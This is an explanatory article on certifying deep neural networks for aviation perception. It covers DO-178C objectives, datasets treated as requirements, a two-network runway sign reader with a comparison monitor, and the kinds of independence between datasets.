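# Independent datasets and data requirements in the certification of deep neural networks for safety-critical perception

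## Why certifying a learned perception system turns on its data

Safety-critical perception turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into facts that a vehicle acts on, such as that a runway lies ahead, a sign marks a holding position, or another aircraft is crossing from the left. Pilots have always done most of this by eye. Engineers now build systems that do it with deep neural networks (DNNs), many-layered functions whose parameters a computer learns from examples. An aviation authority must approve such a system before it can fly on a certified aircraft. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

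Approval requires evidence that the developers worked in a disciplined way and that the product does what it should and nothing else. Industry and authorities agreed long ago on what that evidence should be for ordinary software. Developers can't produce much of it for a DNN, so approval depends more on evidence about the images used to train the network.

### How a detection network learns

A detection network takes in an image and returns boxes, each with a class (such as "runway") and a confidence score. A function *f* maps each image to its correct answer, but nobody knows how to write *f* as a program. Training uses pairs of images and answers to look for an approximation to *f*, and the answers may contain some error. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) define supervised learning this way in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the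 Swiss company Daedalean. People often provide the answers, which are called labels. For the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), outside contractors follow precise instructions to mark the visible edges of the runway in each image, and each batch then undergoes a quality check on a random sample.

The training program feeds the network a handful of images at a time. It computes a loss *L*, a single number for how far the boxes, confidences and classes lie from the labels, and then shifts every parameter (or weight) *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

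*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used a variant of this rule to train a network to find airport signs, with batches of 13 images, a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 30 passes through the training images. After training, the developers freeze the weights. A detection network can have millions of weights, and engineers don't choose any of them individually.

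Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. Dmitriev and colleagues had 500 synthetic images and put 55% of them into a training set, 15% into a validation set and 30% into a test set, which comes to 275, 75 and 150 images. Only the training images move the weights. The validation images serve to compare versions of the network and to choose settings such as the learning rate, and because the developers keep whichever version scores best on them, that score flatters the network. The test images are there to estimate how the finished network will do on images it has never met. (In software engineering "validation" means something else, an independent check that a system meets its users' needs, as the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML* warns.)

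The estimate from the test set is reliable only if the test set plays no part in the design. Cima and colleagues allow developers to try several models on it, but under careful control, since each trial weakens the guarantee. Even so, it is easy to let the test set influence the design. Dmitriev and colleagues enlarged their collection in rounds, from 100 images to 500, until the network reached the precision they wanted on the test images. This is a sensible way to find out how much data a task needs, but it means that the test results helped decide when to stop adding images.

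### How conventional airborne software earns approval

Certification relies mainly on two documents, ARP4754 and DO-178C. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers following it assess how each function can fail and how severe the result would be, then assign each component a corresponding design assurance level (DAL). For the runway detector just mentioned, this analysis led to level C and a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. DO-178C governs the software through a list of objectives, and the DAL determines how many of them apply.

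| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives for low-level requirements apply | Structural coverage needed from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Yes | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | Yes | Decision |
| C | Major | Yes | Statement |
| D | Minor | No | None |
| E | No safety effect | No | None |

Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls the ideal result of this refinement an "actionable specification". Such a specification requires the program to finish in a state where condition φ holds if condition ψ held at the start. A developer who can write φ has also defined wrong behaviour, which is any outcome that does not satisfy φ.

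Every step leaves trace links in both directions. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line that traces back to no requirement is suspect.

Structural coverage is another way to check that the code matches its requirements. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for. The coverage required gets stricter from level C to level A. For example, a line of code might permit reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground *and* a sensor check has passed. One test with both conditions true executes the statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which the decision comes out false. Level A requires modified condition/decision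 coverage, which means showing that each condition by itself can change the outcome. That takes three tests: both true, only the first false, and only the second false. This is demanding and informative for ordinary control software, whose behaviour depends on thousands of such branches.

### Where the chain breaks

A typical layer in a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. The code for this is a short loop, which is the same for a network that reads signs and one that reads handwriting. The two networks behave differently because of their weights and constants, not because of branches in the code.

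Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, checked each DO-178C objective to see which still work for a neural network. Traceability does not, because a training algorithm sets the weights jointly to lower one overall number, so nobody can identify the weights that implement "recognise a holding-position sign" or say what a particular weight is for. Structural coverage can still be achieved, but it provides almost no evidence of what the network will do with the next image. In an experiment they cite, one randomly picked input executed 100% of a network's code.

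Researchers have tried to repair the measure by counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Goodloe judges such coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful either. A developer could instead treat the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows for as parameter data items, but would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is practical for a small table of settings, though Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

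They found that these problems do not arise at level D. In their workflow the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. Text requirements, tests against those requirements and ordinary configuration control are enough. Existing rules can therefore accommodate a network whose failure would have only minor effects, such as one that reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, but the gap remains from level C upwards.

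### The dataset as the specification

Some learned components can still be checked against a specification. Goodloe's example is collision avoidance. Engineers know how to build such a system by conventional means, so they can write down what a learned version must do and check it. Cofer (2023), of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes a network that failed to turn its aircraft away from an intruder at minimum distance. This counts as a fault because engineers can state in one sentence what the network should have done.

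Perception offers no such line. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, and has no answer beyond many gigabytes of pictures. Researchers do have one precise property to check, local robustness. A network *N* is robust around an image *x*₀ if

‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) for every image *x*,

that is, if no change smaller than δ alters the classification. It is a useful property, but a network that is steadily wrong around *x*₀ has it too, and someone still has to supply the *x*₀. Even here the check leads back to a collection of images and their labels.

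Much of the later work depends on treating data as requirements. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Practical guidance* that the data "encode the requirements" that developers want the model to embody. Dmitriev and colleagues turned this into certification practice in their case study of the sign detector. They treated the training set as the network's requirements and reviewed it for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the higher-level written requirements. Under this approach, a wrong label is a wrong requirement, and if the written requirements mention fog but the dataset contains none, a requirement is missing.

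The analogy is good up to a point. A requirement such as "recognise every sign closer than 75 metres" covers an unlimited number of scenes, whereas a dataset covers only the scenes it contains. How the network behaves in other scenes depends on the training algorithm and to some extent on luck. Goodloe likewise objects that testing can support at best a statistical argument, because a network's response to inputs it has not seen is nowhere precisely defined. The developers of the runway detector narrowed the gap by including in the training data every runway the system would encounter in operation, which they call healthy overfitting. This can work because the runways can all be listed, but the possible variations in weather, glare and dirt on the lens cannot.

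A second weakness bears directly on independence. A test cannot find an error in the specification when both come from the same source. Suppose the labelling instructions mistakenly tell annotators to leave out the stretch of runway before a displaced threshold. The training and test sets then both omit that stretch, so the network learns to omit it and passes the test despite the error.

EASA and Daedalean built a development process around these points in their first joint project, which ended in 2020. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left and tests climbing on the right. The new process is a W, because learning adds a second descent and ascent in the middle. In the account by Cima and colleagues it runs as follows:

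1. The team writes the system requirements and allocates some of them to the learned component.
2. It creates training, validation and test sets according to those requirements, which may involve collecting, labelling and processing data.
3. It fixes the metrics, the candidate architectures and the computing environment, and then trains until it has a best-performing model.
4. It evaluates that one model on the test set, studies the failures and passes them to the safety assessment.
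5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and checks that the performance has survived the move.
6. It verifies, independently, that it used the data correctly throughout and that the data correspond to the requirements, in completeness and in representativeness.
7. It verifies the whole against the system requirements, as in any other project.

Conventional development has no counterpart to the sixth step.

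### Two channels in place of the missing evidence

Good data management does not restore the trace links, and above level D the developers have to account for their absence. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed an architectural solution, and Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, applied it to a system that reads runway signs. Two dissimilar networks, or channels, process the scene in parallel, and a safety monitor compares their outputs and blocks them when they disagree too much. The developers argue that comparing the networks will reveal unintended behaviour in either one, so they no longer have to show that each network contains none. The monitor itself is a comparison with a threshold, which a programmer can write, trace and cover in the usual way.

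This is an old practice in aircraft design, and its strength depends on how the channels fail. If each network is wrong on one image in 100 and the failures are independent, both are wrong together on one image in 10,000. If they fail on the same images, both are wrong on one in 100, and the second network adds no protection on those images unless the two are wrong in detectably different ways. Different architectures, programming languages and development teams help make the errors more independent. But a network learns its behaviour from data, and Dmitriev and colleagues identify a dataset shared between the networks as a significant source of common errors. They therefore require the two networks to be trained and tested on independent datasets.

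### The rules in December 2026

There is no finished standard yet for certifying an airborne DNN. The industry is waiting for one called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing through a joint committee that has existed since 2019. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and publication was planned for June 2026. The standard was not published then, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the companion volume of use cases.

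The 2025 draft is deliberately narrow. It covers only supervised learning models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment results in a level above DAL C or the equivalent for ground systems. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee had no agreement on guidance for levels A and B. The draft therefore excludes fully autonomous taxiing, for instance, which Dmitriev and colleagues place at level B or A.

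EASA has taken two approaches. The first is a series of concept papers that tell applicants what to expect. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or team up with them. EASA calls its objectives usable but not definitive guidance, though it may apply them to individual projects in the meantime. Among other things, applicants have to define quality requirements for their data and verify the data against them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3, which extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.

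The other track leads to binding rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment on the trustworthiness of AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It is the agency's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Data is near the centre of EASA's summary, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes. Organisations would have to define the operational domain of each system, meaning the conditions under which it is to work, and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent those conditions. They would also have to provide traceability, quality controls and "independence between data sets". In that context the phrase most naturally means keeping one network's test images separate from its training images. The summary does not mention the further requirement of separate data for two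 redundant networks.

NPA 2025-07 is deliberately general, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet answered them or published the second proposal.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications. Its pathfinder was a small network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function. The network replaces a heavier algorithm, which gave the FAA something to compare it with. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA worries that the joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. Yet the FAA too treats the dataset as a specification, since its list of what applicants must show includes data completeness,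 on the ground that data must cover the valid inputs "to define the intended behavior".

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that with two dissimilar networks and a monitor, each network needs only level D for the system to reach level C. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not reduce the level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not reduce it for the Collins network either. EASA's position, as reported, may still allow a reduction for a network that is one of two dissimilar channels, which is a stronger reason. An applicant who wants to build a level C system from two level D networks would still have to convince the authorities, and could not do so without showing that the networks do not make the same mistakes.

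## A runway sign reader with two networks and two datasets

Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center built the Runway Sign Classifier (RSC). They first took a single-network version through the objectives for level D, then rebuilt it in 2023 with two channels for level C. The two-channel version is a prototype that has not run on aircraft hardware.

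### One sign reader at three levels

Airport signs with a red background give pilots mandatory instructions, such as holding short of a runway, and those with a yellow background give information. The network receives a camera image scaled down to 128 × 128 pixels, returns a box around each sign, and classifies the sign as mandatory or information. In the single-network design, a conventional text-recognition program then crops the image to the box and reads the lettering.

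The harm a mistake can do depends on how the aircraft uses the output, so the group defined three variants. RSC-FB (for "flight bag") is the level D version that reads signs aloud to the pilot. RSC-SM looks for signs such as "do not enter", warns the crew, and brakes if they don't react. It belongs at level C, and the pilot can override it, as Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, notes. RSC-AU would guide an aircraft that taxis by itself, at level B or A depending on the size and type of aircraft. The 2023 study builds RSC-SM. (The letters SM stand for "safety monitor", because the whole system watches over the pilot's taxiing. Confusingly, the component that compares the two networks has the same name, and "monitor" below always means that component.)

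### Eight requirements for the architecture

For level C, the group kept the functional requirements from level D and added eight requirements on the architecture. It separately wrote the operating conditions as requirements on the datasets.

| ID | Requirement | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| RSC-A1 | Two dissimilar networks detect signs independently | YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN |
| RSC-A2 | A monitor compares their outputs and blocks them if they differ beyond a tolerance | Same class, and box overlap of at least 0.32 |
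| RSC-A3 | The networks have dissimilar architectures | One-stage detector with a 19-layer core; two-stage detector with a 50-layer core |
| RSC-A4 | Developers train and test the networks on independent datasets | FlightGear images; X-Plane images |
| RSC-A5 | The software uses different programming languages | MATLAB; Python |
| RSC-A6 | The networks run on dissimilar electronic hardware | No target hardware |
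| RSC-A7 | Different people implement the networks | Different developers |
| RSC-A8 | Different people or groups verify them | No account of who verified which |

Seven of the eight would be familiar to engineers who design redundant flight controls. They protect against coding errors, compiler faults, defective chips or one person's misreading of the specification. RSC-A4 addresses errors that come from shared images, such as one in the group's own earlier work. When Dmitriev and colleagues investigated why their first network was failing tests, one of the most common causes was a fault in the image-generating setup that slightly misplaced the label boxes. Two networks trained on those images would both have learned to draw misplaced boxes, even if they differed in architecture, language, hardware and author. The monitor would have passed their output because the two networks agreed.

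The requirement does not define "independent", however. The group met it by using a different flight simulator for each network.

### Building the two channels

The first channel is YOLOv2, the network from the level D study. It is a small detector designed for speed, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass, starting from a few standard box shapes. The developers chose four shapes, all 15 pixels high and between 15 and 70 pixels wide, to match the signs in their training images.

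Its images come from FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator. A script fetched the position of each sign from the simulator's airport database, then placed a virtual camera at varying distances, sideways offsets and headings along an assumed taxi route. At each camera position, it captured a frame and calculated the sign's bounding box, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The script produced about 30 labelled images a minute on an ordinary laptop processor. The group generated about 1,000 images at four American airports, in different weather and at different times of day, and kept the 500 described earlier.

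The group chose Faster R-CNN for the second channel. One part of this network proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second part classifies each region and refines its bounding box. A different developer built it in Python from a standard software package and left most settings at their defaults, since the network reached the required performance without tuning. It was trained on images made with X-Plane, a commercial simulator also used to train pilots.

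The developers kept the two image collections in separate repositories so that images from one could not accidentally get into the other. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of source code, handles thousands of image files poorly. They therefore used an extension called DVC, which stores the images on a server while Git tracks a small text file that points to them. This gives a certifier a record of which images went into which network, but it does not address errors that both simulators might share.

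### How the monitor compares two boxes

The monitor receives a class and a box from each network. If the classes match and the boxes overlap enough, it passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it sets a validity flag to false, which tells the rest of the aircraft to ignore the result. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes *A* and *B* share divided by the area they cover together:

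IoU = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose the first network draws a box 50 pixels wide and 15 high, and the second draws one of the same size 10 pixels further right and 3 pixels lower. They share an area of 40 × 12 = 480 pixels and together cover 750 + 750 − 480 = 1,020 pixels. The IoU is 480/1,020 = 0.47, which is above the threshold of 0.32, so the output passes. If the second box is instead 15 pixels further right and 5 lower, the shared area falls to 350 pixels and the combined area rises to 1,150. The IoU is then 0.30, and the monitor blocks the output.

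This tolerance is generous, since two boxes of equal size can sit half a box-width apart and still pass. In the level D tests, a single detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the true box by more than 50%. The looser limit makes sense because if one network errs a little to the left and the other a little to the right, each can be acceptably close to the truth while the two are far from each other.

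Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold to keep availability, the share of the time in which the system delivers a usable output, above 95%. They ran both networks on the FlightGear test images, recorded the IoU of each pair of boxes, and fitted a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The fit had parameters α = 5.88 and β = 3.01 and a mean of 0.66. They then set the threshold at 0.32.

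One of the published numbers can't be right. The paper gives the standard deviation as 0.54, but for a Beta distribution

σ² = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)],

which with these parameters comes to 0.0226, so σ is about 0.15. No quantity confined between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5 in any case. The mean does agree with the parameters, so this looks like a slip in one figure, and the threshold survives it. Under the fitted curve only about 1.8% of box pairs fall below 0.32, which would leave the output available about 98% of the time. A threshold of 0.39 would have been enough for 95%. The spare margin could be meant for images where the classes differ or where only one network finds the sign, but the paper doesn't explain it.

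A more serious problem is that the group chose the threshold based only on availability. Lowering the threshold makes the output available more often but also lets more wrong outputs through, and nobody measured how many get through at 0.32.

### Failures that the monitor cannot catch

A comparison catches an error only when the two networks differ. For an image with one sign in it, the possibilities are these:

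| First network | Second network | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, boxes close | Passes | Correct output |
| Right | Right, boxes too far apart | Blocks | Loss of availability |
| Right | Wrong, or finds nothing | Blocks | Loss of availability |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Blocks | Loss of availability |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Passes | False information marked as valid |
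| Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Sees no disagreement | Missed sign, no warning |

The last two rows are the dangerous ones. Both are coincident failures, meaning that both channels are wrong on the same input.

Because the sign reader has only two classes, its networks are more likely to be wrong in the same way and let false information through. If both networks detect a red mandatory sign but misclassify it, both must classify it as an information sign, so they agree and the monitor passes the error. The class check can therefore expose a misclassification by one network, but not by both. In a system with 40 classes, two networks that misclassify the same sign might well choose different wrong classes.

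For a system meant to stop an aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, the joint miss is the worse of the two. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but under its published rule two empty outputs match. The earlier tests don't help much either, because in the level D study a network passed a poor-visibility robustness test if it either detected the sign correctly or reported nothing. That criterion makes sense for a device that reads signs aloud, since the pilot is also looking. In RSC-SM, however, both networks could pass that test and still miss the same sign.

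In the earlier example, two networks are each wrong on one image in 100. If every error is a missed sign and the misses are independent, exactly one network finds the sign on 1.98% of images, so the monitor blocks about 2% of outputs. If the networks always miss the same signs, the monitor never blocks an output. The second network then adds no protection, yet availability is higher, so high availability isn't evidence that the design is safe.

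The monitor can also block a correct warning, when one network detects the "do not enter" sign and the other misses it. A crew that notices the invalid flag is no worse off than a crew without the system, because they know they have to rely on their own eyes. But at the required 10 images a second, an availability of 95% means a blocked image every two seconds on average. A practical design would have to combine results over several images before it reports anything to the crew.

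### From two level D networks to a level C system

ARP4754 lets designers take credit for system architecture when they assign assurance levels. Its rules are precise enough that Bieber, Delmas and Seguin formalised them in *DALculus* and built a tool that checks or optimises an allocation of levels. In comments that EASA published on an earlier rule proposal, NPA 2016-07, Airbus cited ARP4754 as the guideline for assigning levels and said that credit for architecture was a principle worth stating.

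A wrong output from RSC-SM could have major effects, so the system as a whole needs level C. With two networks and a monitor, one faulty network can't produce a wrong output unless the other makes a matching error at the same moment. If the two networks are independent, this is much less likely than a single fault, so less rigour is acceptable in developing each network. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded in their 2022 proposal that level D is enough for each. Nothing checks the monitor, so it would have to meet level C on its own, which is feasible for a short conventional program.

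The 2023 study then goes through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. Three of them come from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. The list leaves out source code, planning, configuration management and other areas where a neural network raises no special difficulty. Dmitriev and colleagues sort the 23 into three groups.

They count 14 objectives as met directly. Several of these depend on the convention that a trained network takes the place of low-level requirements. For example, the objective "low-level requirements are developed" is met once the developers have trained the networks, and testing those networks on images shows that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. Peer review satisfies most of the other objectives. A certifier who rejects the convention would have to reassess many of the 14.

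Four more objectives concern the executable code, including whether it complies with the low-level requirements. The group tested the networks as models on a computer and proposed to later compare these models with the code on the aircraft's hardware. This is an established technique and probably the least controversial part of the analysis.

The remaining five, according to the paper's text, are justified by the architecture. The detailed analysis supports only four:

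- identifying derived low-level requirements, those that go beyond the higher-level ones, and passing them to the safety assessment;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level requirements;
- showing that tests cover the low-level requirements;
- showing that tests execute every statement in the code.

The fifth objective is test coverage of data coupling and control coupling, the ways software components exchange data and trigger one another. The group considers traditional methods sufficient here and does not rely on the architecture, but it did not apply those methods in this study. The remaining work looks routine.

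Nobody can produce the usual evidence from a neural network for the four objectives on the list. The group instead offers two dissimilar networks and a monitor, the same argument it made for lowering the networks from level C to level D. If an authority accepts that reduction, the networks never had to meet these objectives. If it rejects the reduction because it doubts that the networks fail independently, the same doubt applies to all four justifications. The tally of 23 therefore adds little support for the two-network design beyond the original claim of independence.

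### How well the results support independence

The group reports an average precision of 100% for Faster R-CNN on its test images. The strength of that result depends on how the group defines "precision". It usually means the share of reported detections that are correct, and a network can score 100% by reporting only high-confidence detections. The developers set a strict confidence threshold of 95%. They looked for the highest possible recall, the share of real signs that the network finds, but published no figure for it. In their earlier study, "precision" meant correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which is usually called recall. If the 2023 figure follows that definition, the network found every sign in the test set, which is a much stronger result.

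Either way, both the training and test images came from X-Plane. Simulated signs are clean, lit according to the simulator's rules and drawn from a limited set of textures. A perfect score shows that the network has learned to find signs in X-Plane, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a faded sign seen through a wet windscreen.

For the level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues also labelled about 50 real images by hand, taken from cockpit videos on YouTube. They used these first to test the YOLOv2 network and then to train it further. The published result, above 99%, covers real and simulated images together. According to Schumann, real images made up 20% of the test set, so the network could have failed on almost 5% of them and still scored above 99% overall. The 2023 study reports no test of the two-network system on real images.

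The paper also does not report how often both networks were wrong on the same image, although the whole design depends on that figure. The group could have started counting these joint failures, since it ran both networks on the labelled FlightGear test images to calibrate the monitor. The count would have been the first direct evidence of the joint failure rate, though weak evidence because the test set was small. If the set still had the 150 images of the earlier study and both networks were never wrong on the same image, a joint failure rate of 2% would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

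Dmitriev and colleagues cite the spread of the IoU values as a sign that the networks are dissimilar. In their conclusion, they write that the divergence fits a normal distribution (elsewhere they fit a Beta) and that this agrees with the dissimilarity they designed in. The spread shows that the networks draw their boxes differently, but it is poor evidence that they fail on different images, because two networks whose boxes differ by a few pixels on every sign they both find can still miss the same signs. The comparison also used images from FlightGear, the simulator on which YOLOv2 was trained, whereas Faster R-CNN was trained on X-Plane, so part of the spread may come from the change of simulator.

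The design would still catch many errors made by only one network, and the displaced labels show that a shared dataset is a hazard. The study demonstrates that a team can build such a system and document it in a form a certifier would recognise. It is still unknown whether using separate simulators made the two networks fail independently.

### Later work on emergency braking

The group planned to take up the fully autonomous variant, RSC-AU, in future work. Its 2024 follow-up, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), assesses a more limited system that uses a neural network to recognise "no entry" signs and can brake the aircraft. Pai (2025), who works at NASA Ames, as Schumann does, revised that assessment in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. His version of the system has only one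 channel, which he calls the weakest arrangement for safety and reliability. He leaves out the automatic brakes and considers only the warning. If the warning fails, the effects are minor because the pilot is still expected to see the sign.

The 2024 study's fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, treated a missed sign as a loss of the warning function. Pai corrects this, classing a missed warning as a malfunction because a warning can fail to appear while the whole system is operational and available. The same applies when both networks of the sign reader find nothing, since the crew gets no indication that anything is wrong.

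He also works out how good the network has to be. The system looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detected it in at least six. The number 12 follows from the geometry of stopping. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. If the network must recognise the sign from 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is 12 images at 10 a second. The safety assessment allows a failure to confirm the sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images, the chance of seven or more misses is

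Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12−*i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is comfortably within the limit. Pai accordingly requires a miss rate of no more than 0.1 per image. Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed 0.19, using a different approximation and a threshold of five detections.

This calculation depends on independence as much as the two-network design does. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, and if dirt hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides it in the twelfth. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, and the chance of failure is 0.1, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirements and insists that developers verify those requirements on realistic, correlated sequences.

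He also uses a deliberately pessimistic formula to estimate how much data the simplest of these checks requires. Developers would need at least 26,393 independent images from a representative source to be 99.9% sure that the measured error rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. The test set for the first sign-reading network had 150 simulated images in its normal range.

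## What it means for two datasets to be independent

The sign reader's requirement RSC-A4 specifies independent datasets, Pai's estimate of test effort requires independent images, and EASA's proposed rules require independence between training, validation and test data. These requirements differ, and evidence that satisfies one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Three relations with one name

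Independence between the training and test images keeps the test score from overstating how the network will perform in service. If the test images resemble the training images more closely than operational images will, the network can score well by remembering the training images. Machine-learning researchers call this problem data leakage.

Independence between the datasets of two channels protects against a shared error that the monitor cannot catch, such as the sign reader's misplaced label boxes. The channels can share such an error even when neither test score is inflated. Their training images can also have nothing in common while each channel's test set contains many leaks from its own training set.

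The statistician's assumption is about the samples inside a single dataset. Samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from one distribution and none carries information about another:

p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ)

Many of the formulas that turn a test score into a guarantee rest on this assumption, and video frames violate it. If a test set of *n* images comes in groups of *m*, and errors within a group have correlation *r*, it is worth only about

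*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent images for estimating the error rate.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper gives three definitions of independence. In a safety assessment, independence minimises common-mode errors, where one cause makes several components fail. In assurance, it means that someone other than the developer does the checking. In data management, two datasets are independent if they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence", which a footnote explains as i.i.d. EASA's objectives for training, validation and test sets rely on the data-management definition. The demand for separate data in two redundant channels falls under the safety definition. An applicant who shows only that the channels have no image in common has addressed the data-management definition but has said little about common-mode errors.

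The reference to i.i.d. also introduces identical distribution, which is desirable between training and test data but can look a lot like leakage. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) checks that the test data lie adequately close to the training data before accepting a split. This is reasonable as long as newly collected test data would show the same resemblance. For example, new images would still cover the same range of approach angles as the training images, but they would not show the same smear on the lens.

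EASA wants all three sets to be independent, but *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) argues that the training and validation sets don't strictly need to be, and that some fast methods of choosing between models violate the condition anyway. The disagreement matters little in practice, because developers already know that a validation score overstates the network's performance.

RSC-A4 requires the two networks to be tested, as well as trained, on independent datasets. But counting coincident failures requires showing both networks the same images. A two-channel system therefore needs one shared test set, separate from both training sets, whatever other data each channel uses.

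### Four grades of independence

EASA expects applicants to state the level of independence they require but supplies no scale. Four grades are enough to sort most claims:

| Grade | What the two datasets do not share | What this rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | Any image | Memorised answers; one bad file in both sets | Near-identical frames of one scene |
| 2. Sessions and places | Any recording session or location | Recognising a scene by its light, lens dirt or surroundings | Habits and slips of the people who prepared both sets |
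| 3. Processes | Collectors, annotators or custodians | One team's slips; developers tuning the network to the test | Mistakes in common instructions, tools or requirements |
| 4. Causes | Anything that could put the same error into both | Every shared error that comes from data | Shared errors from outside the data, such as a scene that is hard for any network |

Software can check grade 1. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files' contents, finds identical files but misses near-duplicates, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that can also find near-duplicates because it uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar.

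For low-criticality uses, EASA would accept less than grade 1 and allow a certain proportion of the data to be shared between the test set and the others. It is easy to calculate how much exact copies inflate the test score. If a share *c* of the test images also appeared in training, and the network gets all of those right, a network with true accuracy *a* will score *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. With 20% overlap, a 90% network scores 92%. The score can't be corrected this way for near-copies, because nobody knows how much the network gains from each.

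Grade 2 deals with dependence between images that are not copies. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, reproduced in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), lists duplicates and non-independent samples as separate kinds of leakage. The link between samples varies by field. In gesture recognition, it is the same person appearing on both sides of the split, and in underwater acoustics it is the same ship. *UniqueShip* (2026) found that random splits of two public datasets of ship noise put the same ships into training and test, and that scores fell once the split kept each ship on one side.

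A reviewer can check grade 2 from time stamps and positions, and grade 3 from records of who did what. Grade 4 is a claim that common causes are absent, which no record can prove, so an applicant can only list the possible causes and remove them one at a time.

The grades of independence do not form a strict order either, because two datasets can come from different teams and still show the same airport. A claim of independence is therefore clearest when it includes a list of which items are separate and which are shared.

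### Splitting runway images by landing

A camera on an approaching aircraft records many nearly identical frames each second. If these frames were split at random, the network would be tested on images taken within a fraction of a second of ones it had trained on. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a runway-landing study by engineers at the company Xwing and a Stanford researcher, therefore splits the data by landing sequence. Images from the same landing cannot appear in both the training set and the test set (the "certification set" in the study).

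| Set | Kind of image | Flights | Images | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real | 45 | 23,442 | 65% |
| Training | Synthetic | Not applicable | 5,000 | 14% |
| Validation | Real | 10 | 4,067 | 11% |
| Certification | Real | 9 | 3,488 | 10% |
| Total as published | | 65 | 35,997 | 100% |

(The image counts add up. The flights come to 64, not 65.)

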